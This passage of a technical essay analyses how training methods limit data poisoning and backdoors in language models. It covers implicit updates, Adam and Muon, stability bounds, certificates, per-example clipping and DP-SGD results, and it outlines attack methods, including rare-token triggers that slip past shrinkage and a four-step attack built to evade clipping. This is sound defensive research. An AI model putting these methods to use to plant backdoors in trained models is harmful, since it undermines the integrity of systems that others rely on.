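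Storing each example's curvature doesn't solve the problem either. Dangel and colleagues calculate that an exact Gauss-Newton matrix for a batch takes as much memory as one copy of the model for each output of each example. They call this infeasible for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary.

The loss-value methods take much less compute, because NGN and the truncated method need only each example's loss and the length of its gradient. A trainer could compute the lengths during one backward pass, discarding each layer's gradients after use, then weight each example's loss and run a second backward pass. This would add roughly one backward pass per step, and the result would satisfy the per-example bound √(γℓ)/m or a tighter one.

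### Optimisers that divide by curvature

Some existing optimisers use curvature, so they are easy to mistake for implicit updates. K-FAC, for example, approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix one layer at a time, ignoring interactions between layers, and divides the gradient by the result. It first adds a small constant, called the damping, to avoid dividing by something close to zero.

The table compares the factors by which three updates multiply a batch's average gradient in two directions, one with high average curvature and one with low.

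| Update | Multiplier at curvature 10 | Multiplier at curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, γ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Implicit on the batch average, γ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0999 |
| Division by curvature plus damping of 0.01 | 0.1 | 50 |

Division by curvature enlarges the step in the flat direction by a factor of 500 relative to the explicit update.

A trigger may well lie in a flat direction, because few examples contain it. Suppose one example in 1,000 contains the trigger and has a curvature of 10 in the trigger's direction, while the other 999 have zero curvature in it. The average curvature is then 0.01. In linear regression, an explicit or implicit step on the batch removes 0.1% of the poisoned example's error, while a full-length step divided by curvature removes half. If the optimiser estimated the curvature from earlier batches without the trigger, the multiplier is 100 and a single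 step removes the whole error.

Dividing the gradient by curvature plus 0.01 gives the same step as an implicit update with a learning rate of 100 on a quadratic approximation to the batch's loss. But this update uses the average curvature, which is a poor guide to the curvature of any single example, and its effective learning rate is very large, close to 100, in directions where that average is near zero.

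Shampoo estimates its scaling from gradients instead of second derivatives. For each weight matrix, it keeps two running averages of gradient products, one for the rows and one for the columns (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*). It then multiplies the gradient by the inverse fourth root of each. SOAP, which is based on Shampoo, uses the same averages to choose the coordinates in which it runs Adam.

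Khona and colleagues traced SOAP's loss spikes at large batch sizes to averages that lagged behind the current gradients. Updating the coordinates at every step and estimating the averages better eliminated the spikes. A rare poisoned example could create a similar mismatch when it first arrives, since the running averages would contain little or no information about the direction of its gradient.

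### Adam and Muon

Khona and colleagues (July 2026) describe Adam-style optimisers as the most common choice for pre-training large language models. The main newer alternative is Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. These models use Muon for only some of their parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it for most of the network but AdamW for the token embeddings (the list of numbers that represents each token), the final prediction layer and the normalisation weights. Smaller research models are trained in a similar way. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses Muon for the hidden weight matrices and AdamW for the rest, with batches of about a million tokens and gradient length capped at 1.0.

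Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This affects busy parameters and idle ones very differently. On a busy parameter, thousands of clean examples determine the denominator, so a poisoned example's effect is still proportional to its gradient, and shrinking that gradient helps.

The embedding of a rare token is an example of idle parameters. If the embeddings are separate from the prediction layer, its gradient is zero unless the token appears in the batch. Suppose a poisoned example then gives one of these parameters a gradient g. The fine-tuning study just mentioned sets Adam's two averaging constants to 0.9 and 0.98, so the first step is 0.1g/√(0.02g²) ≈ 0.71 times the learning rate. As the averages decay, later steps continue in the same direction, and the parameter moves about 7.8 times the learning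 rate in total.

The gradient g cancels out of this calculation, so a very large gradient moves an idle parameter no further than an ordinary one, which limits the effect of extreme examples. But a gradient a thousand times smaller also moves it just as far, as long as it is still well above the tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator. Diluting the poison in a batch of 1,000 therefore makes no difference to this parameter, and neither does an implicit update that shrinks the poison's gradient by a factor of eleven before passing it to Adam. An attacker who builds a trigger from rare tokens could avoid most of the shrinkage this way, at least in the embeddings.

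Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix of averaged gradients is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon sets all of these strengths to approximately 1. If a common pattern has a strength of 10 and a rare one has a strength of 0.01, both end up about equal, so the rare pattern grows by a factor of 1,000 relative to the common one. The update's length no longer depends on the gradient's length, which limits the update from the whole batch but not any example's share of it.

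Two things moderate this effect. Muon equalises the strengths only approximately, so very weak patterns may stay below 1. Random variation between clean examples also spreads over many directions and may drown out a single poison. There is still some reason for concern, because a backdoor is a rare association between a trigger and a response, and *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that Muon outperforms Adam at learning "tail-end", or rare, associations.

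Larger batches dilute a poisoned example, but by less than their size suggests, because trainers also raise the learning rate. Khona and colleagues scale it with the square root of the batch size, so with SGD, quadrupling the batch doubles the learning rate and halves each example's contribution to the update. They tested batches of up to 100 million tokens and models of up to 72 billion parameters, and found that Muon and SOAP still trained well when AdamW had begun to deteriorate.

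Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Khona and colleagues calculate that with 256 experts and eight in use per token, an average expert sees about 3% of the batch. If all the tokens in a poisoned sequence passed through the same expert, the sequence would make up 32 times as large a share of that expert's data as of the whole batch. Under Adam or Muon, how far the expert's weights move depends more on this share than on the gradient's absolute size.

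### Repeated visits

Shrinking each step gives little protection if the model trains on the same poisoned example many times. Consider a linear model trained on one example at a time with γ‖x‖² = 0.1. Each implicit step divides the poisoned example's error by 1.1, and each explicit step multiplies it by 0.9. If nothing reverses these changes between visits to the example, 25 visits remove 91% of the error under implicit updates and 93% under explicit ones. Implicit updates raise the number of visits needed to remove 90% of the error from 22 to 25.

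Dividing the gradients by a batch size of 1,000 slows learning much more. Explicit updates would then need about 23,000 visits to reach 90%, and implicit updates solved separately for each example would need about 25,000. The attacker can reach those counts with more poisoned examples, more copies of each or more epochs. The model would take just as long to learn an equally rare correct example, so the trainer would probably raise the learning rate.

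Training on clean examples can reverse some of the poison's effect between visits to the poisoned example. Let p be the model's progress towards the attacker's label, from 0 to 1. If the clean data removes 10% of p between visits, the model settles into a cycle in which p just after each visit is 0.50 with implicit updates and 0.53 with explicit ones. If the clean data removes only 1%, these values rise to 0.91 and 0.92.

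This pull from clean data is probably a greater obstacle to attackers than the implicit update is. To lower a model's general performance, an attacker has to contradict clean examples that the model keeps training on. A backdoor can avoid this conflict by using a trigger that appears in no clean example. Clean data then doesn't pull the model back, and p approaches 1 however short each step is.

### When short steps add up to a short distance

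Limiting how much a poisoned example can change the model in one step limits its effect on the finished model only if later steps don't amplify that change. Research on algorithmic stability studies this question. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) call a training algorithm uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most a fixed amount. They wanted to explain why trained models work on new data, but the definition also suits poisoning because it covers any replacement, including one chosen by an attacker.

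The analysis compares two hypothetical training runs that start from the same point and use the same sequence of examples, except that one dataset has been altered. When both runs train on the same clean example, the distance between their parameters may grow or shrink by some factor. When they train on the altered example, the distance can also grow by the length of the steps taken there.

For convex losses, a clean implicit step never increases the distance. Hardt and colleagues credit this result to Rockafellar, and it takes only a few lines to prove. Let the two runs start a step at u₀ and v₀ and end it at u₁ and v₁. The implicit equation gives u₀ = u₁ + γ∇ℓ(u₁), and likewise for v. Subtracting one from the other and squaring the length gives

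‖u₀ − v₀‖² = ‖u₁ − v₁‖² + 2γ(∇ℓ(u₁) − ∇ℓ(v₁))·(u₁ − v₁) + γ²‖∇ℓ(u₁) − ∇ℓ(v₁)‖²

The last term is a square, and the middle one cannot be negative if ℓ is convex. The distance at the end is therefore no greater than at the start.

Suppose an attacker adds k poisoned examples, each is used E times during training, and no use moves the parameters by more than b. The clean run takes no step at those points. For convex losses, the finished models are then at most k × E × b apart, or k × E × b/m if the trainer solves for each example separately and averages over m of them. This is the same total given earlier for the direct pushes alone, but here it also covers the resulting changes in the clean examples' updates. If each poisoned example replaces a clean one instead, the limit doubles, because both runs take a step.

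Suppose a logistic regression model trains with learning rate γ = 0.01 on inputs of norm at most 10. The gradient's norm never exceeds the input's, so no step can exceed 0.1. With 100 poisons and 40 epochs of single-example updates, the bound on the total shift in the weights is 400, which is too large to be useful, but with batches of 1,000 it is 0.4. A shift of 0.4 can change the score of an input of norm 10 by at most 4, so the poison provably cannot reverse any prediction that the clean model makes with more than 98.2% confidence.

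However, explicit SGD has the same guarantee at low enough learning rates. Hardt and colleagues show that an explicit step on a convex loss doesn't increase the distance if the learning rate is at most 2 divided by the greatest curvature. The greatest curvature here is 25, so the limit is 0.08. The implicit update extends the guarantee to higher rates, but higher rates also allow longer steps.

Adding a filter that rejects examples with high losses would break this proof. Once the poison has shifted the model, the two runs could reject different clean examples, and each difference would push them further apart. A loss with a bounded gradient, such as the logistic loss with a limit on input length, doesn't have this problem.

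The guarantee improves if every loss curves upward by at least μ in all directions, for example because of an added penalty on large parameters. Each clean step then reduces the distance, so the effect of earlier poisoned steps fades. For explicit SGD with random sampling, Hardt and colleagues prove that altering one of n examples shifts the parameters by at most 2L/(μn) on average, where L is the greatest gradient length. Altering k examples multiplies the bound by k. With L = 10, μ = 0.1 and 0.1% poison, the bound is 0.2 no matter how long training lasts, which solves the problem of repeated visits. However, a penalty that strong may also prevent the model from fitting the clean data well.

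These proofs cover plain SGD. Hardt and colleagues left open whether momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, makes training more or less stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) has since taken up that question. Schaipp and colleagues note that their theory of how stable each method is at high learning rates covers neither momentum nor methods such as Adam.

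### Growth in neural networks

Neural-network losses are not convex. A weaker condition, weak convexity, allows a loss to curve downward by at most some amount ρ. The middle term in the equation above can then be negative, and a clean implicit step can multiply the distance between two runs by up to

1 / (1 − γρ)

as long as γρ is below 1. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (2022) uses proximal steps of this kind in its proofs, with γρ = ½, where the formula allows the distance to double.

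In training, γρ would normally be much smaller, but there are many steps. If γρ = 0.001, a single step can increase the distance by only 0.1%, but over 10,000 steps the distance can grow by a factor of (1/0.999)^10,000, or about 22,000. A poisoned example that moved the parameters by 0.0001 at the start could therefore shift the finished model by 2.2. Explicit SGD has almost the same worst case, because its factor per step is 1 + γρ if the upward curvature is not too large. Shorter steps on the poisoned examples reduce the initial shift, but they don't stop clean examples from enlarging it later.

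A falling learning rate limits the growth. Hardt and colleagues analyse explicit SGD with a learning rate of c/t at step t, on losses whose curvature stays between −β and β. Then a difference that arises at step t can grow by a factor of about (T/t)^(βc) by step T. If βc = 1, a difference from step 1,000 can grow tenfold by step 10,000, and one from step 10 can grow a thousandfold. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) objects that the step sizes this result requires can be "prohibitively small for convergence".

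The result also depends on when a poisoned example happens to come up. A single poisoned example in a large dataset probably won't come up until training is well under way, when the learning rate has already fallen. An attacker with 100 poisoned examples can expect the first to come up about 100 times sooner.

Actual training seems much less sensitive than the worst case. The distance between the two models would grow by a factor of 22,000 only if all 10,000 clean examples had the maximum downward curvature exactly along the line between them. Steps with upward curvature along that line bring the models closer together. If 60% of the steps increased the distance by 0.1% and 40% reduced it by 0.1%, the distance would grow by a factor of only about 7.

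Hardt and colleagues measured the distance by training pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one randomly chosen example. They used three image datasets and one text dataset. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where their theory gave only an exponential bound. It grew faster when they put the changed example at the very beginning of training, most noticeably on ImageNet.

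They also found that halving the learning rate roughly halved the gap between training and test error, and that this gap tended to rise and fall with the parameter distance. Lowering the learning rate can therefore make the finished model somewhat less dependent on individual examples, even without implicit updates.

This is less reassuring about attacks than about accidental errors, because each dataset had only one replacement example, and it was an ordinary one. Poisoned examples can repeatedly push the model in one direction, and the attacker can look for a direction in which clean examples do little to counteract the push.

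### What certificates can prove

A poisoning certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given result. The strongest kind calculates the worst possible attack exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Each solution the solver finds is a working attack, and each upper limit it proves is a valid guarantee. The answer is exact when the best attack found reaches the proven limit.

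Each model has a single linear layer, and the training sets contain 80 to 320 examples. On a synthetic dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only when the attack flipped fewer than six labels. With six or more, it still gave a valid but inexact guarantee. The guarantees also apply only to one particular starting point and one order of the data.

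At each training step, older certificates update the range of parameters an attacker could reach and round it outward. They can handle larger networks, but the rounding accumulates, much as the worst-case growth factors do. In Sosnin and colleagues' experiments, these methods could not certify any correct predictions because the datasets were smaller than those in earlier work.

Sosnin and colleagues apply their method to ordinary SGD and note that it could also work with other gradient-based optimisers. An implicit update in linear regression would fit easily because the solver already handles equations with unknowns on both sides. This would allow an exact comparison of implicit and explicit updates against the best possible attack, but only for very small models.

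Certificates for larger models usually change the training procedure. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train many models, each on a random sample of the data with random noise added, and combine their predictions by vote. They use an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how far an attacker can alter the distribution of these noisy samples, and therefore each class's share of the vote. If the leading class is far enough ahead, the attacker cannot change the prediction.

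Much of the protection comes from training each model on a small sample. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each sample has 100 examples, the average sample contains one poisoned example, and about 37% of samples contain none. Adding noise also masks small alterations to the poisoned examples that are sampled. Using only two of the digits in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of predictions against backdoors with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could not certify any predictions when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. In this test, the attacker could make only small changes to each image and could not change the labels.

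This requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which would be infeasible for a large language model. Rose and Oprea's proof does not use any facts about how each model learns, and they suggest that using them might give stronger certificates. Such a proof could, for example, use a limit on each example's step. Differential privacy can also give guarantees, by combining per-example clipping with noise.

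At least one certificate does apply to models with billions of parameters, but it avoids gradients altogether. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, adjust language models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters after their main training. Their method proposes a random change to the model, compares versions on the whole dataset, and keeps only the result of the comparison. In the simplest case, each example casts one vote for the better version. If an attacker controls m of s independent votes in each of b comparisons, the probability that the final model changes is at most

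b(2m + 1) / √(2πs)

With 100 comparisons, a million votes and one poisoned vote, the limit is about 12%. With only 10,000 votes, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A poisoned example has just one vote, however extreme it is, so the limit doesn't depend on the size of a gradient or the curvature of the loss. But the guarantee applies only to the final adjustment, so it doesn't cover a backdoor that entered the model during pre-training.

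## What tests of per-example clipping show

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of implicit updates against poisoning, in which the same model trains on crafted examples with implicit and then explicit steps. The closest is Toulis and Airoldi's robust-estimation experiment, but no attacker chose the corrupted labels, and the loss was already robust.

Researchers have run such tests on per-example clipping, which also limits how much one example can change the model in one update. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. Most of the tests come from privacy research, because differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) clips each example's gradient and then adds random noise to each batch's clipped gradients. A test of DP-SGD is therefore good evidence about clipping only if the researchers also ran it without the noise.

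### How a clipped step differs from an implicit one

The table shows how far one update moves w in the one-parameter model, starting from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The clipping threshold is 2, which leaves the ordinary example's gradient unchanged.

| Example | Explicit step | Implicit step | Clipped step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (x = 1, y = 3) | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Mistyped label (x = 1, y = 300) | 29.9 | 27.2 | 0.2 |
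| Large input (x = 10, y = 30) | 20 | 1.82 | 0.2 |

The length of a clipped step is at most the learning rate times the clipping threshold C, whatever the loss. The length of an implicit step depends on the loss and its curvature, so with squared loss an attacker can lengthen it without limit by choosing a more extreme label.

The difference persists over a long run. With 99 ordinary examples and one mistyped label, clipped training settles around w = 3.02, while implicit training averages 5.97. With the extreme input from the earlier comparison (x = 10, y = −30) instead, clipped training gives 2.98 and implicit training gives 2.45. Each further bad example shifts the clipped result by another 0.02, until there are as many bad examples as good ones. These figures come from simple calculations, not published results.

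Clipping is worse in one respect, because it doesn't account for where the example's minimum lies. At w = 2.9, the large input still has a gradient of length 10, so the clipped step is 0.2 and w overshoots the minimum at 3, reaching 3.1. The implicit step is 0.09, which leaves w just short of the minimum. With a loose threshold, an example with high curvature can move the model further under clipping than under an implicit update.

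For most poisons, though, clipping is the stricter of the two, so an attack that succeeds against tight clipping would probably also succeed against implicit updates. An attack that clipping stops might still succeed against implicit updates, because clipping may have stopped it through a fixed limit that implicit updates lack.

### Clipping as an estimate of the median gradient

There is a mathematical link between clipping and proximal steps, which Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2024), in *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*, derive. (Schaipp also led the later work on the stability index.) Suppose the trainer keeps a running estimate m of the typical gradient, and g is the latest gradient. The mean of many gradients is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. The geometric median, which is much less sensitive to outliers, is the point with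 the smallest average distance. A proximal step towards the median chooses the m that minimises

τ‖m − g‖ + ½‖m − old m‖²

where τ is a step size. The solution is

new m = old m + clip(g − old m)

where "clip" shortens any vector longer than τ to length τ. The model's parameters then move by the learning rate times the new m, in the opposite direction. If the estimate restarts from zero before every step, this is ordinary gradient clipping with threshold τ. If half the squared distance replaces the distance, the result is momentum, which estimates the mean.

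Clipping is a kind of implicit update to an estimate of the gradient, while the parameters themselves take an explicit step. The "loss" in the proximal problem is the distance between two gradients. It behaves like the absolute loss in robust regression, which is why each update to the estimate has a fixed maximum length. The training example's own loss and curvature don't enter the problem. The theorems about implicit steps on the parameters, including the guarantee against overshooting, don't carry over to clipping.

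Ordinary clipping also gives only a crude estimate of the median gradient, because it keeps no information from earlier steps. Schaipp and colleagues compared it with a version that carries its estimate from step to step, on a simple problem with very heavy-tailed noise. The version with the running estimate reached a much lower loss. Averaging five gradients per step did not converge.

They then trained small language models on two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and fine-tuned a third to answer questions. The running median beat SGD with momentum on the first two tasks and matched it on the third. It did worse than ordinary clipping on WikiText-2 and did not match Adam. Clipping each coordinate separately always did worse. They used no poisoned data in these tests, and they clipped the gradient of each step, not of each example. The results are evidence that robust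 gradient estimates can train a language model reasonably well, which a defence would need, but not that such estimates stop an attack.

### Clipping the whole batch

Large-model training usually clips the batch's average gradient, as the K2-Horizon developers did. Whether clipping comes before or after averaging matters a great deal when one example is extreme.

If a batch of 100 contains 99 clean gradients of length 1 that point the same way and one poisoned gradient of length 1,000 at right angles to them, their average has a clean part of length 0.99 and a poisoned part of length 10. Clipping that average to length 1 leaves a clean part of about 0.1 and a poisoned part of almost 1, so the update is nearly all poison. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging leaves a clean part of 0.99 and a poisoned part of 0.01.

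*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) makes the same comparison for systems in which many contributors send in gradients. It shows that if the cap is applied after the gradients are summed, an attacker who alters one contributor's gradient can steer the whole update, however small that contributor's share of the total. If each gradient is capped at η before summing, M altered contributors can shift the update by at most Mη in total. This attacker sets gradients directly, which someone who only plants examples cannot do, but the per-example limit follows the same arithmetic and grows in proportion to the number of poisoned examples.

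### The gradient-shaping experiments

In 2020, Hong and colleagues tested per-example clipping with and without noise, calling the approach "gradient shaping". They used clipping to shorten the poisons' unusually long gradients and noise to reduce the differences in direction. They tried clipping thresholds from 0.1 to 8 on small models: logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The data were Purchase-100 (shopping records in 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

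Clipping worked best against a single poisoned example. The attacker knew the model's parameters and altered a correctly labelled example so that its internal representation in the network resembled that of a chosen target. After training on clean data, the model trained for another 50 epochs with the poisoned example included. Without a defence, this attack succeeded on 46.6% of targets for logistic regression on Purchase-100 and 50% for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for selected settings of the defence, with the relative accuracy drop in brackets.

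| Model and data | Success with clipping alone | Success with clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | 9.3% (below 0.1) | 9.0% (below 0.1) |
| Fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | 1.3% (0.04) | 0% (below 0.1) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 21.0% (0.48) | 21.2% (0.15) |

Nearly all of the protection came from clipping. The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because clipping alone roughly halved the network's accuracy, and adding noise made the drop smaller. Noise normally lowers accuracy, so the 0.48 may reflect the difficulty of training at a clipping threshold of 0.1 more than any benefit of noise.

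Clipping alone did not stop attacks that used several poisons. On Purchase-100, the success rate stayed above 94% at every threshold from 8 down to 0.1. Clipping did raise the average number of poisons an attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43, with a relative accuracy drop of only 0.011, but lower thresholds gave no further benefit. Hong and colleagues explain that a single poison appears at most once in a batch, whereas several can appear in the same batch and add up, even after clipping.

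With a clipping threshold of 4, enough noise cut this attack's success rate to 7.1% for logistic regression and to zero for the fully connected network. The relative accuracy drops were 0.748 and 0.612, respectively, so the defended models had lost most of their usefulness.

The experiments on indiscriminate poisoning used logistic regression to tell dresses from coats, with 10,800 clean images and up to 4,320 poisons. When the poisons were ordinary images with flipped labels, the relative accuracy drop was 0.028 without a defence, and clipping at a threshold of 4 reduced it to 0.011. A stronger attack devised by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues caused a drop of 0.178, and clipping at 2 increased the drop to 0.217. Adding noise didn't help in either case.

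The stronger attack used 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. Clipping limits each copy separately, so thousands of copies can still push the model in the same direction. Clipping also shortens the gradients of clean examples. In this attack, clipping at 4 raised the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length from 2.5 to 3.6. Hong and colleagues call these poisons unrealistic. A search for duplicates would certainly find them, which is a reason to remove duplicates before training, but this doesn't make clipping a stronger defence.

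Another of their experiments is relevant to fine-tuning. They trained a logistic regression model normally on clean data, then retrained it on poisoned data using DP-SGD's two changes, with light noise. The single-poison attack succeeded on 17.8% of targets instead of 46.6%, and the attack with several poisons succeeded on 61.6% instead of 100%. When they instead trained privately first and retrained normally, the single-poison rate fell to 16.7%. The attack with several poisons still succeeded on every target, but needed 3.5 poisons on average instead of 1.8.

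### An attack designed for clipping

Hong and colleagues used existing attacks, none of which was designed to get past clipping. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) soon introduced an attack designed for that purpose. Standard attacks make the model's error on each poisoned example as large as possible, which lengthens the gradient, so fewer poisoned examples can have the same effect. Clipping removes that advantage by limiting the gradient's length.

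Their attack looks for a direction in which clean examples push very little:

1. Find the direction in which the clean inputs vary least.
2. Create an input in that direction, about as long as an ordinary one.
3. Give it the label that the model considers least likely.
4. Insert several copies.

The poison's gradient may be no longer than anyone else's, but the clean data do little to hide its effect or oppose it.

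To measure the effect, the researchers trained hundreds of small models, some with up to eight poisons and some with none, and checked how reliably a test on the finished model could tell the two groups apart. They scored each attack by taking the logarithm of how many times more often a telltale result occurred in one group than in the other, then dividing by the number of poisons. With 500 models in each group, they could establish a score of at most 4.54. Against clipping without noise, a standard backdoor (a white square in the corner of a Fashion-MNIST image) scored at most 0.11, while the new attack scored 4.54 when every model started from the same parameters.

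With the usual random starting parameters, tighter clipping weakened even the new attack, which was designed for clipping. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's score fell from 0.79 at a threshold of 2 to 0.10 at a threshold of 0.5, while training accuracy stayed between 96% and 98% throughout. On Purchase-100, the score fell from 4.52 to 1.52 between the same thresholds.

These scores measure whether an auditor can detect the poison's effect, not whether the attacker can make the model misclassify a useful target. Random starting parameters make detection harder by adding variation between models, but they do not necessarily make any one model safer.

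Few studies seem to have tested attacks of this kind on larger networks with per-example clipping. The nearest work is on federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. In *SparseFed*, a 2021 study of attacks on such systems, clipping each participant's update greatly reduced the damage to two robust averaging rules when the attackers did not collude. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) also examines backdoor attacks on differentially private federated learning. Participants in federated learning can edit their own updates, so these results may overstate the danger to ordinary training.

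### A backdoor in a language model

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tested DP-SGD on a much larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned some of the 67,349 short training texts by inserting the meaningless token "cf" at a random position and setting the label to the attacker's choice. They ran DP-SGD at ε = 8 and ε = 1, where a smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy.

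| Poisoned texts | Attack success, no defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisons, the defence turned an attack that almost always worked into one that almost never did. At ε = 8 the model's accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points from 95.8%. At ε = 1 it fell by up to 7.6 points, for little extra protection. With fifty times as many poisons, however, the defence had almost no effect, so testing it against only one of these quantities would be misleading.

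Waheed and colleagues did not run clipping without noise, so their experiment can't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise. The results differed little between ε = 8 and ε = 1, which may mean that clipping produced much of the effect, as it had in Hong and colleagues' single-poison tests, but that is only a guess. They also used a standard attack that was not adapted to clipping.

ONION, a much simpler defence than DP-SGD, did better against large numbers of poisons. It deletes words that look out of place to a language model. It kept the attack's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every quantity of poison tested, and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The trigger, "cf", was easy to detect because it makes no sense in a film review. A trigger made of ordinary words would be harder to filter, while DP-SGD does not depend on recognising the trigger.

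Waheed and colleagues describe earlier work by Jagielski and Oprea in which privately trained models could be more susceptible to poisoning than undefended ones, measured against a non-private baseline. Privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same examples.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Clipping provides a formal privacy guarantee only when combined with noise, which also limits what an attacker can achieve. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. An outcome can be any property of the finished model, such as containing a working backdoor. Practical versions also allow a tiny additional probability, δ.

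The guarantee extends to groups of examples but weakens exponentially as the group grows. Jagielski and colleagues state the standard result that if k examples change, the factor is e^(kε), and the allowance for δ grows too.

Suppose that training on clean data would produce the attacker's desired behaviour by chance once in 1,000 runs. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, one poisoned example can raise that probability to at most 0.7%, two to 5.5% and three to 40%. With four, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker. The bound stays below 100% for up to six poisoned examples at ε = 1 and up to 69 at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 8 a single one takes it above 100%.

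The same idea can limit the damage instead of the probability. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) score each attack, with a lower score when the model does what the attacker wants. They prove a limit on how low k poisons can push that score. Waheed and colleagues restate the result as a minimum number of poisons: reducing the score by a factor of τ takes at least (1/ε) × log τ. A tenfold reduction therefore takes at least three poisons at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 the theorem does not rule out achieving it with one.

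Waheed and colleagues say that their results follow this pattern, and they roughly do, since the protection fades as the number of poisons grows. But the theorem doesn't explain why the model resisted 67 poisons. At ε = 1, the factor for that many poisons is e^67, or about 10^29, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. The resistance had some other cause, such as the way this particular attack interacts with clipping.

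A better attack might remove some of that extra protection. For the attack designed for clipping, the effect per poison was mostly within a factor of about 7 to 12 of the maximum that the privacy analysis allows, so the theoretical limit isn't drastically too high for a handful of poisons.

Researchers also use DP-SGD to certify individual predictions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers attackers who both poison the training data and alter the input when the model is used. Its experiments fine-tune an image network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a clipping threshold of 1, noise three times as large, and batches of 128. That much noise in so small a batch would severely hinder a model trained from scratch.

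### A language model trained privately from the start

Google's VaultGemma shows that per-example clipping is possible in large-scale pre-training. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the developers' report, Google trained the one-billion-parameter model with DP-SGD on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2, a Google model trained without DP-SGD. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight language model with private pre-training. Each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the developers clipped the gradient of every sequence separately. This took 2,048 specialised chips, each processing 64 small groups of sequences per update.

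The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with δ around one in ten billion. It applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to whole documents or authors. A long document can fill several sequences, and the sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For a short page that appears seven times, the factor in the guarantee rises from e^2 to e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee may be worthless against an attacker who controls just one web page.

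The noise may still protect against more poisoned sequences than the guarantee covers. Judging by the size of the dataset, each sequence came up about four times in training. If its clipped gradient always pointed the same way, its total push would be about 4C. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.61C per update, which accumulates to about 194C over 100,000 updates. Matching one standard deviation of that accumulated noise would take nearly 50 poisoned sequences, all pushing in the same direction. This rough calculation assumes a constant learning rate and ignores how later training affects both the push and the noise. The developers tested for memorised text and found none, but they did not test for backdoors.

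VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly and Gemma 3 1B answered 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0%. *VaultGemma* puts the gap at roughly five years of progress and compares the private model with GPT-2, from 2019.

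Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, checked the factual claims in articles that the models wrote. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same data as VaultGemma. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it predates all of the Wikipedia articles used to check these claims and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

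Rare facts and backdoors pose the same problem for the trainer because both are associations that appear in very few examples. Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it, using invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs with a clipping threshold of 1 and various amounts of noise. With clipping and no noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared just once per epoch. With noise added to give ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch, or 900 in all. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of the facts, even at that frequency.

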